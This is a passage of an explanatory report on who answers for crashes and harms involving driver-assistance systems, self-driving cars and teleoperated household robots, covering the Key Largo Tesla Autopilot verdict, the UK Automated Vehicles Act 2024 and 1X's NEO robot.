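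Autopilot combined cruise control, which manages the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a level 2 system on SAE's scale, so the driver has to watch the road at all times. Off highways, the software limited the cruise control to 45 miles an hour. McGee overrode the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, and reached 62. The dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake, but Autosteer kept steering.

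McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. "I dropped my phone, and looked down," he told police, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). About 66 seconds after the message appeared, the car ran through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

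McGee later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance that takes 11 seconds to cover at 62 miles an hour. The car's data show that it detected a stop sign 61 metres ahead, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not sound a warning or brake.

By a rough calculation, braking at 8 metres per second squared from that point would have stopped the car in about 48 metres, before it reached the sign. With only a warning, a driver who took a second and a half to respond would have passed the sign at about 48 miles an hour and needed another 28 metres to stop.

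### Tesla's records of the driver

Autopilot measured the force of drivers' hands on the steering wheel to check whether they were paying attention. After three warnings it shut off for the rest of the drive, which the court papers call a strikeout. In three months McGee had 23 strikeouts, about one for each 100-mile commute. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again, which took him two and a half minutes on average. On the day of the crash, he had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another.

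Tesla's software recorded McGee's lapses automatically, while Uber's managers would have had to watch hours of video to learn as much about their operators. Yet Tesla did not significantly restrict McGee's use of Autopilot.

Tesla argued that any delay in the reminders was irrelevant because the sensor had detected McGee's hands on the wheel during the last 20 seconds. The plaintiffs replied that this showed the sensor was inadequate, since it could detect his hands but not that he was looking away from the road. Their expert Mary Cummings said a camera facing the driver would have worked better.

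### Manual, warning or refusal

Tesla stated in the car's manual that Autosteer was for use "only on highways and limited-access roads". McGee could have opened the manual on the car's touchscreen, but according to Cummings he did not know he could.

Warnings inside the car are harder to miss. Each time a driver turned on Autosteer, the car displayed a message about keeping hands on the wheel and being ready to take over. But the same message appeared on freeways and county roads, so it did not help drivers recognise when they were on a road the system was not designed for.

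Tesla could also have programmed Autopilot to start only on the roads it was designed for. The car could use GPS to determine a road's class, curvature and speed limit, and Tesla already used the type of road to set the 45-mile-an-hour cap. Autopilot would not start if a seatbelt was unfastened, a door was open or the headlights were off. Tesla's expert admitted that the company could have restricted Autopilot to its intended roads in 2019 and had chosen not to.

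General Motors already limited its Super Cruise system this way. Tesla replied that Super Cruise needed stricter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The distinction is reasonable, but McGee's hands were apparently on the wheel when he crashed, so holding the wheel was not much of a safeguard.

A driver-assistance system cannot enforce every limit by refusing to operate. A map can show that a road has no central divider, but not that it is icy. If the system is already on, it also has to return control to the driver before the car leaves the highway, so the simplest time to refuse is when the driver first tries to turn it on.

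Designers also have to decide what a driver may override. Tesla enforced one limit on Card Sound Road, the speed cap, and McGee overrode it by pressing the accelerator. Drivers sometimes need to accelerate out of danger, so disabling the pedal would be unsafe. But Tesla could have ended Autosteer, after a loud warning, once a driver had overridden the cruise control for more than a few seconds. Instead, the cruise control stopped braking while the car kept to its lane at 62 miles an hour, and the lane-keeping made it easier for McGee to look away.

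### The NTSB's recommendation and Tesla's reply

Tesla had already received advice about the use of Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. In May 2016, the driver of a Model S on Autopilot died when the car hit a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida. The road was divided but had intersections. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads, but the software allowed automated steering there at up to 90 miles an hour, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017).

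The investigation led to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The board recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards to limit the use of such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and that they find better ways to sense whether drivers are paying attention. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said manufacturers should be able to enforce the limits with GPS maps, KQED reported.

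Tesla said publicly that it would consider the recommendations "as we continue to evolve our technology" and that Autopilot improved safety overall. It did not reply to the NTSB. Tesla also contends that NHTSA (2020) rejected the recommendations in a later letter. When McGee crashed, 19 months after the NTSB adopted its report, Autopilot still worked on two-lane county roads.

NHTSA later criticised Autopilot on similar grounds. When it closed an investigation in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what the system could do. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role. The agency also considered the name "Autopilot" misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

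Tesla had already recalled just over two million cars in December 2023 because their controls were "insufficient to prevent misuse". About 98.8 per cent had the new software by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The software still lets drivers use Autosteer away from controlled-access highways. Teslarati reports that it checks drivers more closely there and eventually suspends those who are repeatedly inattentive.

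When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had been enough. Cars with the new software had kept crashing, and the agency counted 20 crashes after the recall. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it. An optional safeguard is likely to help drivers like McGee least. He used Autopilot for 84 to 91 per cent of his driving time and restarted it within minutes of each strikeout.

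### Each side's case

McGee was not a defendant at the trial. The plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled, according to Fortune (2025). Bloom had dismissed two of the four claims against Tesla. The manufacturing-defect claim failed because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design, and the misrepresentation claim failed because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. The jury therefore had to decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately.

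Under Florida law, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, whether they use it as intended or in another way that the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen. Misuse is therefore not a complete defence if the company should have expected it. The defect must have been a substantial cause of the injury, but not necessarily the main one.

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep drivers attentive, and failed to warn or brake for things it had detected. McGee testified that he had thought of it as a "copilot" that would stop for obstacles. The plaintiffs also relied on claims by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, including one from 2016 that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers.

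In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself. The same share of the two million recalled cars would be about 140,000.

The evidence about Musk had two weaknesses. McGee said Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy the car. The court also criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers for taking statements out of context, calling this "misleading" and "manipulative", according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025).

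Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, argued that Tesla should have suspended Autopilot for a week after each strikeout. McGee had already had one that day, so Autopilot would have been suspended when he crashed. Tesla objected that earlier suspensions would have changed the timing of later strikeouts. Bloom replied that McGee would either have improved his driving or have been much more likely to be under suspension. Bloom's reply is mostly convincing, although a driver careful enough to avoid a strikeout can still drop a phone. Tesla has since introduced week-long suspensions.

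Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He admitted he knew it was his job to stop at signs. Tesla said that its collision warning and emergency braking were meant for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one, and that there was no evidence any other car would have stopped. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot, and other people run the same stop sign in ordinary cars.

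### How the damages reach $243 million

The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent (Marquette University Law School, 2025). Dividing damages by share of blame is called comparative fault.

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These are evidently Tesla's share. Dividing each by 0.33 gives full losses of about $59 million and $70 million, so the sum works out as follows:

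- Total compensatory damages: about $129 million
- Tesla's 33 per cent: $42.6 million
- Punitive damages against Tesla: $200 million
- Total owed by Tesla: $242.6 million

The other $86.5 million or so is the share of the loss that the jury attributed to McGee. He had already settled, so his 67 per cent share of the fault reduced what Tesla owed without creating a new debt for him. Tesla's 33 per cent share does not reduce the punitive damages, which are meant to punish. Although the jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash, the company therefore owes nearly twice the full compensation.

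Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only for something like reckless disregard for human life. Bloom let the jury consider them because the NTSB had warned Tesla of the danger and Tesla could have restricted Autopilot. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court had reached the opposite result in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, finding that the system was "state-of-the-art" and met industry and regulatory standards. Bloom declined to follow that decision, partly because the court had ruled at an earlier stage and with less evidence.

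### The appeal

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). After the verdict, Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn it, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in a decision that became public on February 20, 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On July 9 the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to reverse the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued the same day that the law should not require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026)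 argued that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to punish. The Chamber's page on the case listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

The argument about the limit depends on which figure the court multiplies. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, so $200 million would be allowed. Three times Tesla's share is only about $128 million. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to no more than its share, and that total compensatory damages should not exceed $69 million. If the court upholds the finding of liability, these arguments could lead to very different totals, in millions of dollars:

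| Possible result | Tesla's compensatory share | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | 42.6 | 200.0 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | 42.6 | 127.8 | 170.4 |
| The same cap, with total compensation cut to $69 million | 22.8 | 68.3 | 91.1 |
| Punitive damages no more than Tesla's share | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.2 |
| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |

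### How far the verdict reaches

In July 2025, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* noted that Tesla had yet to face a significant finding of liability in an Autopilot case. The Key Largo verdict shows that a jury can hold a carmaker partly responsible even when the driver admits fault and was required to supervise the system.

The verdict does not create a rule that carmakers must enforce an operational design domain (ODD). The plaintiffs offered several theories of what was wrong, and Tesla has asked for a new trial if the evidence fails to support even one of them, which suggests that the verdict does not identify the theory the jury accepted. The jurors may have cared more about the missing warning than about the road. Another jury could hear the same evidence and choose a different percentage of fault, and the software has changed since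 2019. An appeal ruling would carry more weight in later cases, though Florida's own courts have final authority over Florida law.

In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. In Key Largo, McGee pressed the accelerator no more than 20 per cent of the way, and Autosteer stayed on until less than two seconds before impact, so Tesla would have a better argument in the Texas case that only the driver was in control.

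### Driver or designer

People who hold McGee solely responsible have a good deal of evidence. He knew that the car would not stop at signs, drove faster than Autopilot would allow, and took his eyes off a road he knew well. One of the plaintiffs' own experts agreed that, in the last five seconds, McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. A level 2 system also depends on a clear division of work. If drivers could pass the cost of their carelessness to the manufacturer, they might take less care, and manufacturers might withdraw features that help more people than they harm.

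The case for holding the designer responsible is that Tesla could foresee the misuse and McGee's victims could not protect themselves from it. Among the drivers of two million cars, some will certainly use Autopilot on the wrong roads and look away, even if any one driver's carelessness may be unpredictable. The NTSB had warned Tesla about drivers misusing the system, and Tesla had a record of McGee's 23 strikeouts. It could have changed every car with one software update, whereas a manual works only if each driver follows it. Blaming only the driver would also make him a moral crumple zone, since Tesla decided how easy the system would be to misuse.

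The case against Tesla is weaker on causation, because nobody can show that McGee would have kept his eyes on the road without Autopilot. That justifies giving Tesla a smaller share of the blame, as the jury did, but not clearing it entirely. It is harder to say whether Tesla's choice was bad enough to deserve $200 million in punishment, especially as NHTSA did not require carmakers to enforce such limits. McGee had agreed to Tesla's terms and could have read its warnings, but Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside a parked car and had no way to know that the approaching Tesla was on Autopilot.

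## A law that assigns responsibility in advance: the UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The victims of the Key Largo crash waited more than six years for a jury to divide the blame. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which became law on May 20, 2024, tries to settle most of the question of who is to blame in advance. It makes a named company responsible for how a self-driving car drives, and it makes the person in the driver's seat immune from prosecution for most of the car's mistakes.

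The Act implements the recommendations of *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the report of a four-year review by the Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland. Much of the Act is a framework that ministers still have to fill in with regulations, and no car appears to have been authorised under it yet.

### Three responsible parties

The transport secretary may authorise a car only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Neither Uber's test car nor Tesla's Autopilot would count as autonomous, because each relied on a person to watch the road. The authorisation must also state the locations and circumstances in which the car meets these requirements, so the operational design domain (ODD) becomes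 part of the car's legal permission.

Every authorised car must have an **authorised self-driving entity**, the company that puts the car forward for authorisation. The Law Commissions expected this to be a manufacturer, a software designer or a joint venture between them. The company must ensure that the car continues to pass the test, and it must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its duties.

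A **user-in-charge** is a person in the car who is in a position to control it but is not doing so because a self-driving feature is engaged. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) give the example of a "motorway chauffeur" feature that can handle only part of a journey.

Some vehicles, such as a self-driving airport shuttle, need nobody at the controls. A **licensed no-user-in-charge operator** must oversee their journeys, detecting and responding to problems. The Department for Transport compares the operator to a bus company, since it must also know where its vehicles are, maintain them and insure them. One company can hold both roles, as Waymo in effect does in California. Using a vehicle with nobody at the controls and no licensed operator is a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

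### One journey on a motorway

Suppose a commuter owns a car authorised to drive itself on motorways except in heavy rain. When the car nears this limit, it issues a transition demand, a signal that the commuter must take control within the transition period, which is 10 seconds in this example.

| Moment | Who answers for a driving offence | Who first pays an injured person |
|---|---|---|
| The commuter drives to the motorway | The commuter | The commuter's insurer, if the commuter was negligent |
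| The car drives itself | The self-driving entity, through regulatory penalties | The car's insurer, without proof of negligence |
| The car issues a transition demand and the 10 seconds run | The self-driving entity | The car's insurer |
| The commuter takes over in time | The commuter, except for trouble the car caused | The insurer, on either basis, depending on what caused the crash |
| The commuter does not respond and the 10 seconds end | The commuter, unless the car fails to deal with this safely | The car's insurer, while the feature stays engaged |

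While the car drives itself, the commuter does not have to watch the road but must stay awake, in the driver's seat and fit to drive, and may not use a mobile phone. They also remain responsible for insurance, tolls, the condition of the car, the security of its load and children's seatbelts. A commuter who moves to the back seat keeps these duties but appears to lose the immunity, which covers only someone in a position to take control.

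If the car speeds, the commuter commits no offence. The government can penalise the self-driving entity, but no court convicts anyone of speeding.

If the car injures someone, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes its insurer pay, even if the injured person is the commuter. Victims therefore don't have to prove that the software was defective, which was the hard part of the case against Tesla. They receive less if they partly caused the accident. The insurer can then try to recover what it paid from the manufacturer or anyone else who was at fault.

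The commuter using the car cannot always claim from the insurer. The insurer owes them nothing if the accident was wholly due to the commuter's negligence in letting the car drive itself when this was not appropriate. The policy may also exclude the commuter's own injuries if the accident happened because they ignored a software update they knew was critical for safety. The insurer must still pay other victims, but the policy may allow it to reclaim that money from the commuter.

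When rain approaches and the car issues its demand for the commuter to take over, it must keep driving safely and legally for the full 10 seconds, covering about 313 metres at 70 miles an hour. If the commuter takes over after six seconds, they become the driver. But if the car was entering a bend too fast when they took over, they are not guilty of a resulting offence as long as they then drive as well as could be expected of a careful and competent driver.

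If the commuter does nothing, their immunity ends when the 10 seconds run out, even though they have not touched the wheel. The Law Commissions wanted this rule as one safeguard. They also expected the car at least to make a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. The commuter keeps the immunity if the car fails to meet the requirement to deal safely with an unresponsive user.

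Suppose the car stops as designed and a van hits it. The commuter could be prosecuted for an offence arising from the stop, because criminal immunity ends when the 10 seconds do. The van driver may still be able to claim from the car's insurer without proving negligence, because the insurance rule, as amended in 2024, depends on whether the feature is still engaged. Each authorisation will define when a feature disengages. If it disengages as soon as the 10 seconds end, an injured person may have to prove the commuter's negligence to get compensation.

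A commuter who relies on the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. The best evidence is the car's data, which the company is likely to hold. Regulations can require companies to share data with public authorities and private businesses such as insurers. A right for users to obtain the record of their own journey would also help, because otherwise a person could have to prove that a warning never came using evidence held by a company with an interest in showing that it did.

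### A car that does not notice the rain

The commuter's legal position is clear if the car detects that it has reached its limit. But a car may misread heavy rain as light rain and keep driving without issuing a transition demand, much as Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes without requesting help.

The Law Commissions considered whether users should have to respond to obvious dangers without a demand to take over. Under SAE's scale, the user of a level 3 car should react to an evident failure such as a burst tyre. German law requires the driver of such a car to take over if obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer drive properly. The commissions rejected such requirements because they conflict with the principle that the user does not need to pay attention.

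In Britain, therefore, the commuter stays immune even though the car is outside its authorised conditions. They lose the immunity only if they tampered with the car to make the feature work there, or knew that someone else had. In a British version of the Key Largo case, if an authorised self-driving feature engaged by itself on the wrong road, the driver would be immune and the company would have to answer to the regulator.

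This seems the right choice for failures that a robot does not detect, because the company can test the car in rain before selling it, while the commuter may be reading. The drawback is that a commuter who notices standing water has little legal reason to act. But sudden interventions can also make things worse, as the York safety guidance warns, and a duty to react to anything obvious would in practice require the commuter to keep watching.

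### How long people need to take over

The 10 seconds in the example is the minimum set by UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads. Experiments do not support one figure for everybody. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that 26 people in a motorway simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over from automation when there was no emergency. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

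Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) compared 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, and more slowly when they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. These findings support keeping the ban on phones, though reading a printed book also occupies the eyes.

Drivers may also take back control of the car before they can steer it well. The steering experiments behind the York guidance suggest that a commuter could take over within 10 seconds but steer badly for the next half minute. The commuter could be legally responsible for all of that driving.

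The Law Commissions relied on a literature review that the transport research company TRL wrote for the Department for Transport. The review found no single accepted takeover time, though some of the earlier reviews it covered had found 10 seconds adequate. Bryan Reimer of MIT told the commissions that the takeover time should depend on what users typically do while the vehicle drives itself, such as eating, texting or watching a film.

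The commissions decided not to specify a period, citing "the absence of reliable evidence". They expected each company to justify its own choice in a safety case and disclose how often users are likely to miss a demand. Parliament followed this approach, and the law requires only that the period be long enough for the user to prepare and take control.

A longer period helps only if the car can predict that far ahead when it will reach its limit. To give 30 seconds' notice at 70 miles an hour, it must recognise the problem about 940 metres away. This is easy for a motorway exit on a map, harder for rain and perhaps impossible for an accident that has just happened. Some users will also fail to respond in time, however long the period is. If it is long enough for 98 per cent of them and a fleet issues 10,000 demands a day, 200 demands a day will end with only the car in control. The car's fallback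 therefore matters at least as much as the length of the period.

Several critics doubt that handing back control can be made safe. Matthew Avery of Thatcham Research, which tests vehicles for British insurers, welcomed the commissions' proposals in *Law Commission report marks necessary step* (2022) but called the early stages of the transition to self-driving "fraught with risk". *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a barristers' commentary from 39 Essex Chambers, notes that a user who is not driving is less aware and less able to take over safely, and describes the rules on transition demands as a way to reduce that danger.

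A substantial minority of those who responded to the Law Commissions wanted a stricter rule, under which a car would count as self-driving only if it could stop outside a live lane when the user failed to respond. The commissions replied that this would hold the car to a higher standard than a human driver on motorways where every lane carries traffic, and might delay a useful technology. That reply is reasonable for a car that has broken down, but less convincing when the user has fallen asleep, because a car that can still drive could often continue to the next emergency refuge.

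Hearing impairments affect one in six people and do not stop them from driving, so a warning that relies on sound would exclude many existing drivers. The commissions recommended signals that people can see, hear and feel. The law requires a demand that anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge can perceive, with particular regard to disabled users. It does not specify vibration, so whether the demand must include it will depend on the regulations.

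### The careful and competent driver

The government must write a statement of safety principles, and Parliament must approve it. The principles must be designed to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer than they would be without these cars.

The Law Commissions had consulted on three possible standards: safer than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, or as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. Some respondents thought all three were too low. Parliament chose the second, which is stricter than the first because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It is harder to measure, though, because crash statistics do not separate careful drivers from the rest. According to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the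 government commissioned research into what the public understands by careful and competent driving.

The car must also have an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. This separate test could catch faults that don't show up in crash figures, such as those of Waymo's cars around school buses. Britain's transport secretary can suspend an authorisation or narrow its conditions after a single traffic infraction, a power similar to the one California used to take Waymo off freeways.

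The government published its draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened on June 17. There are ten, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), by the transport technology association ITS UK, supports the draft and describes principles on matters such as adapting to road and weather conditions and operating within defined limits.

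### Honesty, penalties and advertising

Regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them about safety. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* therefore makes it a crime for a self-driving entity or licensed operator to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information it must provide. Prosecutors do not have to prove intent, but a company can defend itself by proving it took all reasonable precautions.

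The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 if the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. A person the company has nominated to take responsibility for the information can also be guilty, as can a senior manager who agreed to the offence.

These rules could apply to a misleading account of a crash, like the one Cruise was accused of giving. They would not make it a crime to make a bad safety decision and report it honestly. For example, Uber's removal of the second operator would not by itself be an offence under them.

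When a car breaks traffic law or a company breaches its requirements, the government can use three kinds of notice:

- **Compliance notices** order the company to prevent a repeat.
- **Redress notices** order it to make up for harm to road users, including inconvenience and annoyance. They could cover drivers stuck behind stalled robotaxis, as in the San Francisco blackout.
- **Monetary penalty notices** impose fines. Regulations will set the maximum, which may depend on the company's turnover.

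Separate government inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does in the United States.

The law also restricts advertising. Ministers can reserve certain words and symbols for authorised cars. It will be an offence for a business anywhere in the world to promote something in a way likely to confuse British drivers into thinking that an unauthorised car can safely drive itself. The maximum sentence is two years.

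The Act's threshold for confusion has not yet been tested. Only a small minority of drivers in Tesla's German survey thought the car could drive itself, but a British driver who believed this would have no immunity under the Act, because the car is not authorised.

### Remote staff in Britain and Germany

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a person who can approve manoeuvres and shut the driving function down. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously.

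Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid white line. The German vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, propose a way round and send the supervisor enough data to decide whether to approve it. The vehicle must not carry out any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger someone. The supervisor must also shut down the driving function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, respond to warnings about the vehicle's condition, and contact the passengers after an emergency stop.

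The Act makes the licensed operator, which will normally be a company, responsible for detecting and responding to problems. Regulations will determine how many remote staff the operator needs and what they do. A car should still count as travelling autonomously if remote staff answer questions, as Waymo's do. It would not count if staff watch constantly and are ready to step in, and it does not count while someone is driving it remotely.

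The two countries also make different parties liable to victims. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, owes compensation regardless of fault, up to a legal limit. The keeper must ensure that someone carries out the supervisor's tasks, and must buy insurance that also covers the supervisor. In Britain, the insurer is directly liable to the victim, and the self-driving entity and the operator answer to the regulator.

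German law gives the supervisor a list of personal duties, and a court can judge the supervisor's conduct against it. The British Act has no such list for remote assistants, but it gives them no immunity either, because its immunity protects only a person inside the car. Either the supervisor or the assistant could become a moral crumple zone if a court looked only at the last human decision.

The Austin school bus case, in which a remote agent gave a Waymo car a wrong answer, shows how the British rules might work. The self-driving entity would avoid a penalty for passing the bus only if the operator's breach of its licensing requirements had wholly caused the infraction. That would be hard to show, because the car's software could not read the signals and then relied on the agent's wrong answer. If one company were both the self-driving entity and the operator, the regulator could penalise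 it either way.

The German system makes it easier to establish who approved a manoeuvre, but the British one may deal better with a shortage of staff, because a supervisor facing hundreds of requests in a blackout has little control over how many people the company hired.

### The position in December 2026

The transport secretary cannot authorise any car until the statement of safety principles takes effect. The consultation closed on September 9, 2026, and as of early December, Parliament does not appear to have approved a statement. The minister responsible expected the full set of rules by late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

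The insurance rule has not applied to any cars either. The 2018 law covers only cars on an official list, and the lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) point out that the list was still empty in June.

Wilson (2026) reports in *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi* that Wayve, a British company, and Uber have already launched a supervised self-driving taxi service in London. Because a person supervises each car, the car is not travelling autonomously in the legal sense, and the supervisor is the driver. If one of these cars killed a pedestrian while its supervisor was looking at a phone, the supervisor would be in much the same position as Rafaela Vasquez.

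The immunity therefore does not cover the people whose job is most like that of the safety driver in the Tempe crash. One reason to exclude them is that a supervisor who could not be prosecuted might pay less attention. But the evidence on automation complacency suggests that the threat of prosecution will not keep people alert for hours. Prosecutors could also consider charging the company under existing corporate manslaughter and workplace safety laws, although the Department for Transport accepts that these leave gaps where companies conceal safety information.

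Passenger services have their own permits, which can cover trials as well as authorised cars. To permit a taxi-like service, the government needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. If the authority does not answer within six weeks, it counts as having agreed. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) has a chapter on who decides. Permit holders must publish reports on how they meet the needs of older and disabled passengers, but the law does not set a minimum accessibility standard.

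The UN's new global rules on automated driving will make some of this work easier. They cover technical approval, including how a manufacturer tests its driving system and monitors it in service. The Department for Transport says UN standards let a manufacturer obtain this approval once for several markets. A car with that approval would still need British authorisation, the step that moves legal responsibility away from the person in the driver's seat. If the car then crossed from Britain to Germany with its self-driving feature engaged, that person would change from a user-in-charge to the driver.

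## Household robots in unfamiliar homes: 1X NEO and remote operators

A household robot has to work in rooms its developers have never seen, without the lanes, signs and traffic laws that a carmaker can prepare for. NEO is a humanoid robot built for homes by the Californian company 1X. When it can't do a chore on its own, a 1X employee can look through its cameras and control its movements from a distance, as a remote driver would with a car.

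1X began taking pre-orders for its household robot NEO on October 28, 2025, for $20,000 or $499 a month. NEO is 5 feet 6 inches (1.68 metres) tall, weighs 66 pounds (30 kilograms) and has a soft body.

### What NEO does alone

1X's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), says NEO can open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights from the first day. It also describes NEO folding laundry and tidying shelves, but gives no success rates. The owner can book a "1X Expert", an employee who guides the robot through a chore it hasn't been trained to do. Recordings of these sessions help train the robot.

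In the first independent test of NEO, by the Wall Street Journal in October 2025, a person in another room controlled the robot in every task, according to DroneXL (2025). 1X's product page, however, says that NEO "works autonomously by default", as quoted in Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). The reviewer Marques Brownlee noted that 1X had labelled two filmed scenes as autonomous, one of NEO answering the door and one of it putting away dishes. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, replied that the company hoped to ship "a mostly fully autonomous robot in 2026".

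BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* estimated that NEO probably could not complete any task longer than about 30 seconds on its own. In a later press release, 1X announced a new AI model that it says lets NEO act in "countless scenarios". Only success rates from ordinary homes could show how much difference the model makes.

Private customers do not have NEO in their homes yet. 1X has started full production at a factory in Hayward, California, and plans to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" on November 3 in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*. Some 1X employees were using spare NEO heads, without bodies, to control devices at home. As of early December, 1X does not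 appear to have announced a customer delivery.

1X also does not appear to have published an intervention rate, which is how often a person has to help or take over. OODA Loop reports that the company has not specified which functions will be autonomous at launch. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) describe the performance data on its website as a general illustration and not a warranty, so buyers can't hold the company to it.

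The most useful figure would be the minutes of human help per hour of work for each chore. Counting sessions would be misleading, because a session might be a ten-second hint or half an hour of remote control.

### What the owner permits

A remote operator cannot take control of NEO without the owner's approval, according to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025). The owner can bar the operator from sending the robot into certain rooms, and 1X can blur the people in the operator's view. Rings on the robot's head change colour when an operator is active. Ynetnews' *NEO* adds that owners set the hours when operators may connect.

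NEO also can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, according to Børnich in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. This excludes most cooking. 1X says the robot can lift over 150 pounds (68 kilograms) and carry 55 pounds (25 kilograms), so the limit on heavy items is not only a matter of strength.

These rules amount to an operational design domain (ODD), but some are harder to enforce than others. Software can use a map to keep a robot out of a bedroom. To avoid hot objects, the robot has to detect which ones are hot, and an ordinary camera can't distinguish a pan just taken off the stove from a cold one. A no-go zone also doesn't keep people away from the robot, because a toddler can walk into a kitchen where the robot is allowed.

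Two of the privacy controls could make supervision harder. Blurring hides faces, but it may also hide a child reaching for the robot's hand. And if NEO gets stuck while the owner is out, the operator has to wait for the owner's approval. That delay could cause harm in some situations, such as when there is broken glass on the floor and a dog in the house.

### The privacy objection

A remote operator can see inside a family's home and open drawers through the robot. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports one Reddit user's fear that police with a warrant could make an operator search a house while the owner was away.

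Børnich told the Wall Street Journal that people who buy NEO accept a "social contract", and said, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." TechRadar reports that owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot.

This is a fair answer for a buyer who understands the arrangement, but guests, children and cleaners have not agreed to it. Opting out of training also does not stop an operator from seeing the room during a session, because the operator has to see a dishwasher to load it.

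1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), published at the launch, covers the company's website and does not mention the robot's cameras or remote operators. It lets 1X give personal information to the police when the company believes in good faith that the law requires it. This clause is common and is not evidence that 1X would let police search a home through the robot. But the owner's approval is a strong protection only if 1X cannot override it. A physical switch that disconnects the operator and a log of every session that the owner can read would let owners check this protection for themselves.

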